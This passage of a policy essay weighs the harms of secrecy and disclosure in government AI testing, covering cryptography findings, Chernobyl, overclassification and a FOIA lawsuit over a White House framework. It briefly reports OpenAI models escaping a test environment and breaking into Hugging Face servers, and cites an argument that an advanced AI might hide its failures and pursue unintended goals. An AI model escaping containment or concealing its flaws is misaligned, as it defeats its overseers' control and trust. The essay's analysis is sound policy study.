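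As with bomb design, the most sensitive document from a biological test may be a transcript that an expert has graded, because a novice can use the marks to see which answers to trust. An attacker who reads that the model matched specialists in troubleshooting might learn only which model to try. Knowing this matters more if anyone can download the model than if the developer can refuse requests and close accounts.

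### Software flaws and weak safeguards

Testing a model on real software sometimes reveals flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has issued a fix or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. This works if attackers need longer to exploit a flaw than defenders need to install the fix.

AI can make a short public description of a software flaw nearly as dangerous as finished attack code, at least when the reader has a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos. Cryptonewz reported in April 2026 that Mythos had turned a publicly known Linux flaw into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. A skilled researcher would normally have needed weeks. Few people had such a strong model in April, but CyberScoop reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five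 English-speaking countries, expected the hacking abilities of restricted models to be broadly available within the year.

The danger of publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards depends largely on who controls the model. A company that hosts its model can add a filter for every user at once. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable within about three weeks of Amazon's report of a jailbreak. Nobody can update every copy of weights that people have already downloaded, so a published method may keep working on them indefinitely. A method that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, so a tester who warns only the first developer could expose the others by publishing. Revealing only that a safeguard failed helps attackers less than revealing the method, since they will try to get around the safeguard anyway.

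### Training methods

Publishing a training method can help a rival catch up without helping anyone carry out an attack. The company loses a commercial lead, but the harm to national security depends on who the rival is, whether it has enough chips to use the method, and what it does with the resulting model.

Many groups could rediscover methods that need only small experiments. But Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments do badly in large ones. Publication would therefore help a rival most if it revealed which ideas had worked in expensive training runs. A list of failed ideas could be almost as valuable, even though it looks harmless.

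Keeping a method secret does not stop others from studying the product. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model when it released a preview in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and published a description of how it had trained the model. Rivals can also distil a model by training their own on its answers. In September 2026 US agencies warned that China-based companies were doing this on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). Secrecy about a method can still preserve a lead, but these cases suggest the lead may last months rather than years.

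### Tests that stop measuring

Developers may accidentally train a model on published test questions if they appear in text collected from the internet. If a test measures dangerous knowledge, training on the correct answers could make the model look more dangerous than it is. Training it to refuse those exact questions could make it look safer, even if it would still answer slightly different ones.

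The effect of publishing a test varies between models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

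If publication spoils a test, testers can write new questions. That is fairly cheap for school arithmetic but expensive for virology, where specialists have to write and check each question. This cost is a good reason to keep questions private while they are still in use, but a weak reason to classify them, because a spoiled test harms national security only if officials then rely on it. It is an even weaker reason to classify retired questions or a general description of what the test measures.

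### A simple estimate

These considerations can be combined in a rough calculation:

harm from publishing = *p* × *a* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that an adversary able to use the fact does not already have it, and *a* is the extra damage the adversary could do with it each month. *t* is the number of months until the adversary would have found the fact anyway or a fix makes it useless, whichever comes first. The result has to be weighed against the defensive gain, which is the damage that publication prevents beyond what a private warning would.

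Suppose testers find a flaw in software that many hospitals use. There is an 80% chance that a capable criminal group doesn't know about the flaw, which it could use to do $50 million of damage a month. The group would need six months to find it, but the software's maker can get a fix to most hospitals in two. Publishing today would therefore cause an expected $80 million of additional damage (0.8 × $50 million × 2 months). The gain might be $10 million, because a few hospitals would disconnect the software early.

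If the testers wait two months, most hospitals will have installed the fix, and the possible damage falls to $5 million a month. The group may have found the flaw by then, so *p* falls to 70%, and its expected discovery date is only four months away. The harm is now $14 million. The gain might rise to $30 million, because publicity would push the remaining hospitals to install the fix and would help researchers find similar flaws.

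Suppose testers want to publish a headline score showing that a model broke into seven of ten simulated networks. An adversary might use the score to choose which model to rent or steal.

| Disclosure (invented figures) | Chance adversary lacks it | Added damage per month | Months | Harm | Defensive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, published today | 80% | $50 million | 2 | $80 million | $10 million |
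| Same flaw, published after the fix | 70% | $5 million | 4 | $14 million | $30 million |
| Headline score | 50% | $0.2 million | 3 | $0.3 million | $5 million |

The exact figures matter less than how large an error would change the decision. The added damage from publishing the score would have to be about 17 times the estimate for secrecy to make sense. For the flaw, the decision depends on when it is published, so a short delay is easier to defend than indefinite secrecy.

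Estimates of expected damage are least reliable for rare catastrophes. If publishing a protocol created a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack costing $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $100 million a month. If the chance were 1 in 1 million, the expected damage would be $1 million a month. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so an official can get almost any answer by choosing which one to use. The judge in the hydrogen bomb case faced a similar problem when he weighed press freedom against nuclear war.

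The calculation also treats all adversaries as one, whereas a careful assessor would estimate each group separately. The groups least likely to have a fact are often the least able to use it, so multiplying a high *p* for amateurs by a high *a* for a foreign intelligence service exaggerates the harm. Publication is also irreversible, which is a reason to wait when the numbers are close and the delay is short.

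### How quickly published results help others

Recent work in mathematics provides unusually direct evidence about *t*. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a certain family of logic problems becomes exponentially harder to solve as they grow. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that by the end of the month, researchers in Bochum, Germany, had used the result to design a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web.

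The Bochum attack does not show that anyone can break real keys. The best general method against P-256, a widely used curve, needs about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. The new attack would be faster for large enough keys, but the researchers did not say how many operations it would need for a key of P-256's size. A team at Zhejiang University in China then announced a version that does not rely on random choices, but it depends on a construction that OpenAI had not described. The published result was enough for outside researchers to start work within weeks, but the missing detail seems to have held back part of that work.

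### The cryptography findings of November 2026

In 2026, publishing an attack on cryptography helped defenders reject a weak scheme before anyone relied on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, described a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Claude developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. Two larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, and no production system was affected. NIST later dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.

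The November findings concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers, which organisations had started to adopt. Both standards are based on lattices, which are grids of points. Anthropic privately gave outside cryptographers its results on lattices on November 16 and published four papers on November 30. The same day, a panel of 21 cryptographers released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

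The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than earlier attacks' as the lattice's structured blocks get larger. But the two standards fix the block size at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, so the improvement barely weakens the keys people use. The panel found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the necessary computer would contain more atoms than the observable universe.

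The case for publishing was strong. Although adversaries almost certainly lacked this result, it gave them almost no immediate ability. The main risk was that someone would improve it, which the panel considered likely in the near future. But publication also gave defenders useful advice, which was to choose the highest security level, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative.

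The two-week delay is harder to judge. It gave the panel time to check whether the attack threatened real keys, but rumors spread before the panel could reassure anyone. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a cryptocurrency executive posted the main paper's title in scrambled form on November 29, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the secrecy a failed attempt at responsible disclosure that had caused unnecessary panic. That criticism has some force for the lattice papers, which had almost no practical effect, but it does not settle how to handle a finding that threatens systems in use.

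On December 2 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

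In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Classification alone probably could not have stopped them from publishing their own discoveries.

The estimate is very different for a practical attack on common encryption. Such an attack could expose bank traffic, private messages and software updates, so *a* could be very large. The new standards already provide a fix, but installing it takes years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must migrate their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027.

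Rediscovery could easily come sooner. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and the Bochum team needed only weeks to build on a related public result. Withholding the methods was sensible, but it probably won't delay rediscovery long enough for the migration to finish. Defenders lose relatively little, because they can install the new standards without knowing how the attack on the old ones works. Researchers, however, cannot check whether the same weakness affects related schemes.

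Even a completed migration to new encryption would not protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warned that they were already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Keeping the method secret for longer still helps, because many of those messages will matter less by the time anyone can read them.

The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders used clues to guess which ones were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", but noted that cryptographers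 use the word more loosely than most people.

This was not proof, because the guidance did not describe the listed algorithms as weakened, and none had been approved for the classified systems it covered. But a foreign intelligence service could follow the same clues, and Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256. Officials could argue that confirming the name would create an attention hazard by directing rival labs' computing power at one problem. Public speculation had already had much of that effect by December 4, but a small company with no cryptographer on staff still did not know what to replace first.

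A lab could also avoid the dilemma by not looking for such weaknesses. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography because he feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet". In their joint statement, the companies argued for continued testing because it gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two separate discoveries support her view, because if one lab had refused to look, the other would still have found a weakness. A less cooperative lab might not have reported it.

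## What harm can keeping this information secret do?

Secrecy does the most harm when it keeps a warning from someone who could have acted on it. Secrecy only partly explains the Chernobyl disaster, the best-known example, because the people best able to fix the reactor already knew about the danger. In AI testing, the harm depends largely on whether anyone with access to the secret findings is independent enough to challenge them.

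### How secrecy lets mistakes survive

Safety tests can contain errors, and secrecy makes them harder to find. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked an exam that developers had long used to compare AI models, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. They could do this because the questions and answer key were public. An agency can ask its own specialists to check a secret test, but fewer people will look, and some may be colleagues of the people who wrote it. If the answer key is wrong, a dangerous model may look harmless. If the agency released its retired questions, outsiders could at least check those.

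Secrecy also stops one company from learning from another's mistake. Suppose government testers find a way around a model's safeguards and classify the method. The developer's cleared staff can fix the model, but a rival that trains its safeguards the same way may release a model with the same weakness. Officials could brief the rival privately if they knew it was affected, but a small developer may have no cleared staff.

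When safety-test findings are secret, customers and legislators have to make decisions without them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, gives an example from 1964 in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box*. The White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Deeks thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force if more of its members had known the truth.

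Officials who don't have to publish their reasons can more easily favor or punish a company. Transformer reported that the June 2026 decision to block Mythos and Fable resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its findings apparently had little effect. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which some attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Without the technical findings, outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked the models to punish Anthropic.

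Employees who see a danger may not be able to describe it legally. An engineer who learns from a classified briefing that her company's model can help people make nerve agents can't warn customers. If her managers dismiss her concern, she can't ask an outside chemist whether she is right. Secrecy can also hide ordinary negligence, as it did when the government withheld the accident report on a 1948 bomber crash from the victims' widows.

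### What the reactor's designers knew before Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The standard account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency corrected their own 1986 report. It includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

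The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. The first was that, under some conditions, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. The second was the design of the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Below the absorbing part of each rod was a length of graphite, and when the rod was fully raised, there was water below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. If nearly all the rods were fully raised, an emergency shutdown could increase the power at first.

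Engineers had warnings about both features. On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel ruptured in the first RBMK at the Leningrad plant and released radioactive material. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reports that operators had disconnected the wrong turbine and were hurrying to restore power with nearly all the control rods raised. A government commission recognised that the design was at fault and in 1976 recommended work on a faster shutdown system, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

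The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Energy Ministry was to run Chernobyl. Yusov and colleagues, who rely mostly on memoirs, write that Energy Ministry staff were not allowed to join the investigation of the accident at Leningrad or read its papers. A trainee from Chernobyl who went to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident could not read the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with the Energy Ministry. Within days the government approved two more RBMK reactors for Chernobyl, including the one that later exploded.

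The second warning came in late 1983, when physicists measured the increase in the reaction as the rods went in during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. One of the institutes responsible for the design called the effect extremely dangerous. In 1984 the chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise. It never imposed the limit, and the IAEA advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people had assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

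### How much of the disaster did secrecy cause?

The two warnings failed for different reasons. Officials withheld the true cause of the Leningrad accident from people who were about to run the same kind of reactor. After Ignalina, the designers told the plants about the problem but did not fix it. Greater openness would have helped mainly with the first failure, though it might have helped with the second if outside engineers had kept asking why nothing had changed.

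After the Leningrad accident, new rules also required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but the operators were not told why. Staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that with fewer rods in the core, steam would speed up the reaction more and an emergency shutdown might fail. The computer that calculated the number of rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. According to a later calculation, the core held the equivalent of eight rods shortly before the explosion.

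Steinberg's commission thought the operators might not have accepted responsibility for protecting the reactor if they had understood this danger. That is plausible, but the operators still broke a rule they knew, and they changed the test plan on the spot when the power fell too low. The IAEA advisers criticised both decisions.

Their conclusions list poor exchange of safety information among several broader problems, including weak regulation, pressure to produce electricity and the lack of independent safety review. They do not name secrecy as a separate cause. Yusov and colleagues call secrecy an indirect factor. Steinberg similarly told Nuclear Engineering International that the weapons ministry's immunity from outside criticism had made it arrogant, but that its designers left the known flaws in place mainly because economics always took priority over safety.

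Secrecy therefore made the disaster more likely but was probably not the main cause. The designers had the information they needed but lacked the will to act on it. The history is a warning about classifying the reasons for a safety rule. If an AI company's staff don't know why they must keep a particular filter switched on, for example, they may treat the rule as a formality when they are under pressure.

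The Soviet government was much more clearly responsible for secrecy after the explosion. A KGB document from July 1986, in the Wilson Center's digital archive, set out which information about the accident to classify. In August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking rules, and did not mention the defect in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this explanation plausible and did not look for another. Outside analysts then struggled to reproduce the power surge from the published data, and some proposed that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

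### How much does the government overclassify?

Some secrecy in AI testing is necessary, so the harm depends partly on how often officials classify information that doesn't need to be secret. In 1994 Congress created a commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its 1997 report described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public often cannot see. It concluded that too much secrecy left policymakers poorly informed and made officials less accountable. It also recommended a law setting out what the government could keep secret, but Congress did not pass one.

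Officials' estimates of overclassification vary widely. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 a senior Defense Department official, Carol Haave, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

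These people had seen many secrets, but they were giving impressions and had not checked a representative sample. They may also have meant different things by "overclassified", which can describe a Top Secret document that should be Secret or a classified document that should be public.

ISOO's 2006 audit had a firmer basis because reviewers read the documents. They checked 1,353 records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives, and judged that 24% clearly should not have been classified and another 12% were questionable. But these were old records that the public had already been able to read, so the error rate for new AI documents could be much higher or lower.

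ISOO (2025) traces its annual reports back to 1979, but the reports' counts of classification decisions don't show how often people were wrong to classify information. Agencies reported about 95 million derivative decisions in fiscal year 2012 and about 49 million in 2017, after which ISOO dropped the count because the figures were unreliable. Even an accurate count wouldn't separate justified decisions from unjustified ones.

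The evidence shows that overclassification is common, but it is not enough to estimate a percentage. Officials have an incentive to overclassify because they rarely face consequences for it, but may lose their careers if they release a real secret. They also have few precedents to follow for AI testing. If an official wrongly classifies a testing method, every later report that describes the method will repeat the error.

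### Kokotajlo's case against building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in April 2025 that secrecy could make advanced AI dangerous. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the first company to build it would hide it for months while using it to develop still stronger systems.

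His argument proceeds in steps:

- Secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to judge whether the system could be trusted.
- A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outsiders for fear of leaks.
- Some failures would be hard to notice because the system would try to hide them, and one such failure in a very capable system could be catastrophic.
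- The group would therefore probably end up trusting a system that did not have the goals they intended.

Kokotajlo also feared that people who controlled such a system in secret could use it to seize power, even if they started with good intentions. Telling the president would not solve this problem. A president who already supported the project might regard an employee who exposed it as a traitor.

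He had once believed that openness would make a dangerous race worse. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn about the project through spying. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which stayed secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their best internal test scores and their arguments that the models were safe, and to let at least 10,000 outside researchers study those models under close monitoring. He did not propose releasing the weights. He guessed that these steps would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking for problems, and wrote that he was not confident in his policy proposals.

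The argument depends heavily on what rivals already know. A foreign intelligence service may well discover that a company has a powerful new model. A criminal group or a smaller American competitor is less likely to find out, so publishing could still help them. Kokotajlo accepts this drawback in the case of bad actors. His case for publishing is therefore stronger for test scores and safety arguments than for detailed attack methods. The 2026 talks about cryptography support his prediction that a few companies and officials could keep an important AI capability quiet for months, although in that case they had a good reason to do so.

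### Deeks's double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes two kinds of opacity that make each other worse when security agencies use AI. Classification hides an agency's decisions from outsiders, and the workings of an AI system are hard to understand even for the officials who rely on it. Deeks writes about how agencies use AI, not how they test companies' models.

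If the military strikes a building that an AI tool wrongly identified as a target, secrecy may keep outsiders from learning which agency ordered the strike or that it used AI. Investigators who do find out may be unable to tell whether the fault lay with the data, the company that trained the model or the officer who trusted it. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". She also argues that secrecy lowers the quality of decisions, because fewer people take part and those who do may share the same assumptions.

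The NSA both helps to assess frontier models and uses AI in its own work. If a secret test found that a model was unreliable at a task the agency already used it for, the agency would have a strong reason to fix the problem but also a reason not to tell its overseers.

### Can cleared reviewers and company reports replace public scrutiny?

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a few experts with security clearances would be enough to check a test, while companies told the public what it needed to know. Chernobyl partly supports this view. The IAEA advisers thought independent technical review would surely have exposed the reactor's flaws, and such a review need not have been public.

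But the reviewers would need full information and the power to act on what they found. The IAEA's advisers were experts, yet they endorsed a misleading account in 1986 because they relied on what Soviet officials gave them. Steinberg's commission later learned more because it obtained evidence independently. The institutes responsible for the reactor refused to hand over its recorded data, so the commission copied documents, some of them radioactive, from the Supreme Court's criminal case files.

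American oversight has had similar trouble. Deeks describes how the office that oversees US intelligence agencies misunderstood the NSA's surveillance tools and gave a false description of them to the court supervising them, even though the judges had access to secrets. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that members of Congress and their staff had the expertise to assess AI systems even if agencies gave them the details.

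The evidence for technically skilled reviewers is better. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic then published, which shows that confidential testing can produce useful public information. CAISI also has respected experts, but Transformer noted that neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to them. CAISI apparently had no influence over the Fable decision, which suggests that expertise and access are not enough.

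Company reports provide some of the missing information, but companies decide what goes into them. A developer has commercial reasons to describe the flaws it has fixed and to say less about those it hasn't. It also can't publish a classified government finding, so a report that mentions no serious cyber weakness may mean that testers found none, or that the company isn't allowed to describe one. Readers couldn't tell which unless the government let companies disclose that they had left something out.

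As a partial remedy, Patel pointed to an existing law that requires the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. The public can now read many of them with passages blacked out. These opinions have revealed how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the court's rules, though the government had long kept the programs entirely secret.

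## Can courts force the release of information that was wrongly classified?

A federal court can order an agency to release a record under FOIA if officials classified it improperly. Judges rarely do, because they usually accept the agency's explanation of why release would be dangerous. The main AI case so far is Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House testing framework, and no ruling on the government's secrecy claims was known as of early November 2026.

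### How judges gained the power to review classification

When FOIA took effect in 1967, Exemption 1 covered any record that an executive order specifically required officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign policy. In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink of Hawaii and 32 colleagues used the law to seek the advice President Nixon had received about an underground nuclear test in Alaska. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that judges could check whether officials had classified the records, but not whether the classification was justified. Judges also could not read the records privately to separate the secret parts from the rest. Justice Stewart agreed with the result but observed that Congress had provided no way to question a decision to classify, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" it might be.

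Congress rewrote the law the next year. Exemption 1 now protects a record only if it is "in fact properly classified" under the executive order in force. The judge considers that question afresh, and the agency must prove that the record qualifies. The judge may read the disputed records privately (in camera review). The agency must also release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so one secret paragraph does not justify withholding a whole report. President Ford vetoed the bill, partly because he thought judges lacked the expertise to overrule officials on military secrets, and Congress overrode the veto.

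The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote in their report that they expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about classified records. Judges have relied on that phrase ever since, which has made their review much less independent than the statute suggests.

### What the judge sees

A requester who has never seen a record can't easily argue that it is harmless. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, tried to reduce this disadvantage in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a case about government personnel reports. It required the agency to list what it was withholding and give a legal ground for each part. Agencies now routinely file this kind of list, called a Vaughn index, with a declaration in which an official explains under oath why the exemptions apply.

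In an Exemption 1 case, the declaration has to show that officials followed the classification procedure and that the contents meet the executive order's standards. The D.C. Circuit (2025) applied that test to a "Glomar response", in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has a record. The NSA could try the same response to a request for its tests of an unreleased model, but it would have to explain why merely admitting that it had tested the model would do damage.

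Judges normally rule for the agency if its declaration is reasonably specific, the predicted harm is plausible, and no evidence contradicts the declaration or suggests bad faith. In *Morley v. CIA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit wrote that "little proof or explanation is required beyond a plausible assertion" of proper classification. Judges may read the records but don't have to, and many decline when they find the declaration adequate.

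Courts have a sensible reason for this caution, because a detail that looks trivial to a judge may reveal something important to a foreign intelligence service that can combine it with what it already knows. But an agency can make that argument about almost any record, and the requester has no way to test it.

Even in a national-security case, an agency must explain a withholding well enough to give the requester a meaningful chance to contest it. The Department of Justice's summary *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes how a Washington judge criticized the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office had withheld pages because they discussed intelligence sources and methods, but it did not describe their general contents. The judge called its declaration and index "little more than boilerplate language".

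### How often requesters win

The legal scholar Paul Verkuil found in *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (2002) that district courts reversed agencies in only about 10% of FOIA cases in the 1990s. That is surprisingly low, given that judges are supposed to decide these cases afresh. The figure covers every exemption, and the rate for Exemption 1 is probably lower because judges defer most on national security. But the figure leaves out records that agencies released during a lawsuit to avoid a ruling, so it understates what requesters gain by suing.

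Even if a requester wins, an appeals court may reverse the decision. In 2012 a district judge ordered the US Trade Representative to release a document explaining how the United States interpreted the phrase "in like circumstances" in a proposed trade agreement. The judge did not believe that disclosure would do the damage officials predicted. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in 2013, holding that the judge should have deferred to the officials' view that disclosure could limit their flexibility in later negotiations.

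Requesters have a better chance when officials have already discussed the secret in public. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of a Justice Department memo on the legality of killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda. Senior officials had defended the legal reasoning in speeches, and the government had released a paper with much of the same analysis. The court refused to treat the reasoning as secret, but it let the government withhold intelligence details. A court could treat an AI test report similarly if officials had announced its conclusions but not its methods.

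### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its requests on August 7, 2026, to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the export-control bureau at Commerce. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the AI framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse launched in July to coordinate with AI companies on finding and fixing software flaws.

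The group asked the agencies to expedite its requests, and FOIA gives agencies ten days to decide whether to do so. The cyber director's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". According to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), the office promised to release the records as soon as it had reviewed them, subject to FOIA's exemptions. Commerce and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline, and the science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

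None of the four agencies could easily claim that FOIA didn't apply to it. The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed its first FOIA regulations in March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), where it affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records".

Its complaint about resources was plausible, since delays had become common across the government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. The Freedom of the Press Foundation cited a Washington Post review of 339 active FOIA lawsuits, which found that agencies had blamed staff shortages for missed production deadlines in 26 of them. But the most important document in this request was only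 seven pages long, and officials had finished it just a week earlier.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to show by September 15 that they had searched properly, and to order them to produce the non-exempt records and a Vaughn index by September 30. Also on September 1, the group moved for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before deciding the whole case. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. The judge also had to consider the interests of the public and of anyone else the order would affect.

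The injunction motion relied heavily on timing. Protect Democracy conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases but listed several precedents. Judges had set deadlines for records on warrantless wiretapping in 2006, on aid to Ukraine during the 2019 impeachment inquiry, and on the census in 2020, so that the records would arrive while they were still useful. Protect Democracy argued that its case was similar because companies were releasing new models every few weeks, and each release meant another use of rules that outsiders could not examine. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose legal protections for companies GOLD EAGLE appeared to need.

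The complaint also cited a July security incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, and two independent research groups published their own investigation the same day. Protect Democracy pointed out that people working on this kind of failure could not know whether the government's framework tested for it. That is a good reason to publish the framework promptly, but it has less bearing on whether an exemption covers the text, because an order to expedite only makes an agency process its records faster.

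### What the government produced in September

The first records arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) described 132 pages from the science office, nearly all of them blacked out. He found little in them beyond the unsurprising fact that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told him that the group expected to agree very soon on a schedule for producing records.

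In a joint status report on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms given to companies for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month. Such agreements usually set dates for processing records and still let the agency claim exemptions, so the October refusal did not necessarily break the agreement.

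### The grounds for withholding all 60 pages

The October 30 letter covered all four agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said it could not reasonably separate any part of the 30 records for release.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
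| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each passage, so Protect Democracy could persuade the judge that officials had wrongly classified the framework and still not receive it.

**Exemption 3** applies when another law bars disclosure. The government relied on the 2015 information-sharing act, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies or others share with it. A company's report of a new method of attack clearly qualifies. The act seems a poor fit for the framework, because officials wrote the framework and rules for submitting a model do not describe a cyber threat. The government might argue that some of the framework's security requirements count as defensive measures, but that would protect only those passages. The trusted partners'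 names did come from companies, but a list of customers is not obviously a threat indicator either. The act was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it. Its expiry would probably not affect these records, because they are all older and the act continues to protect information shared before it lapses.

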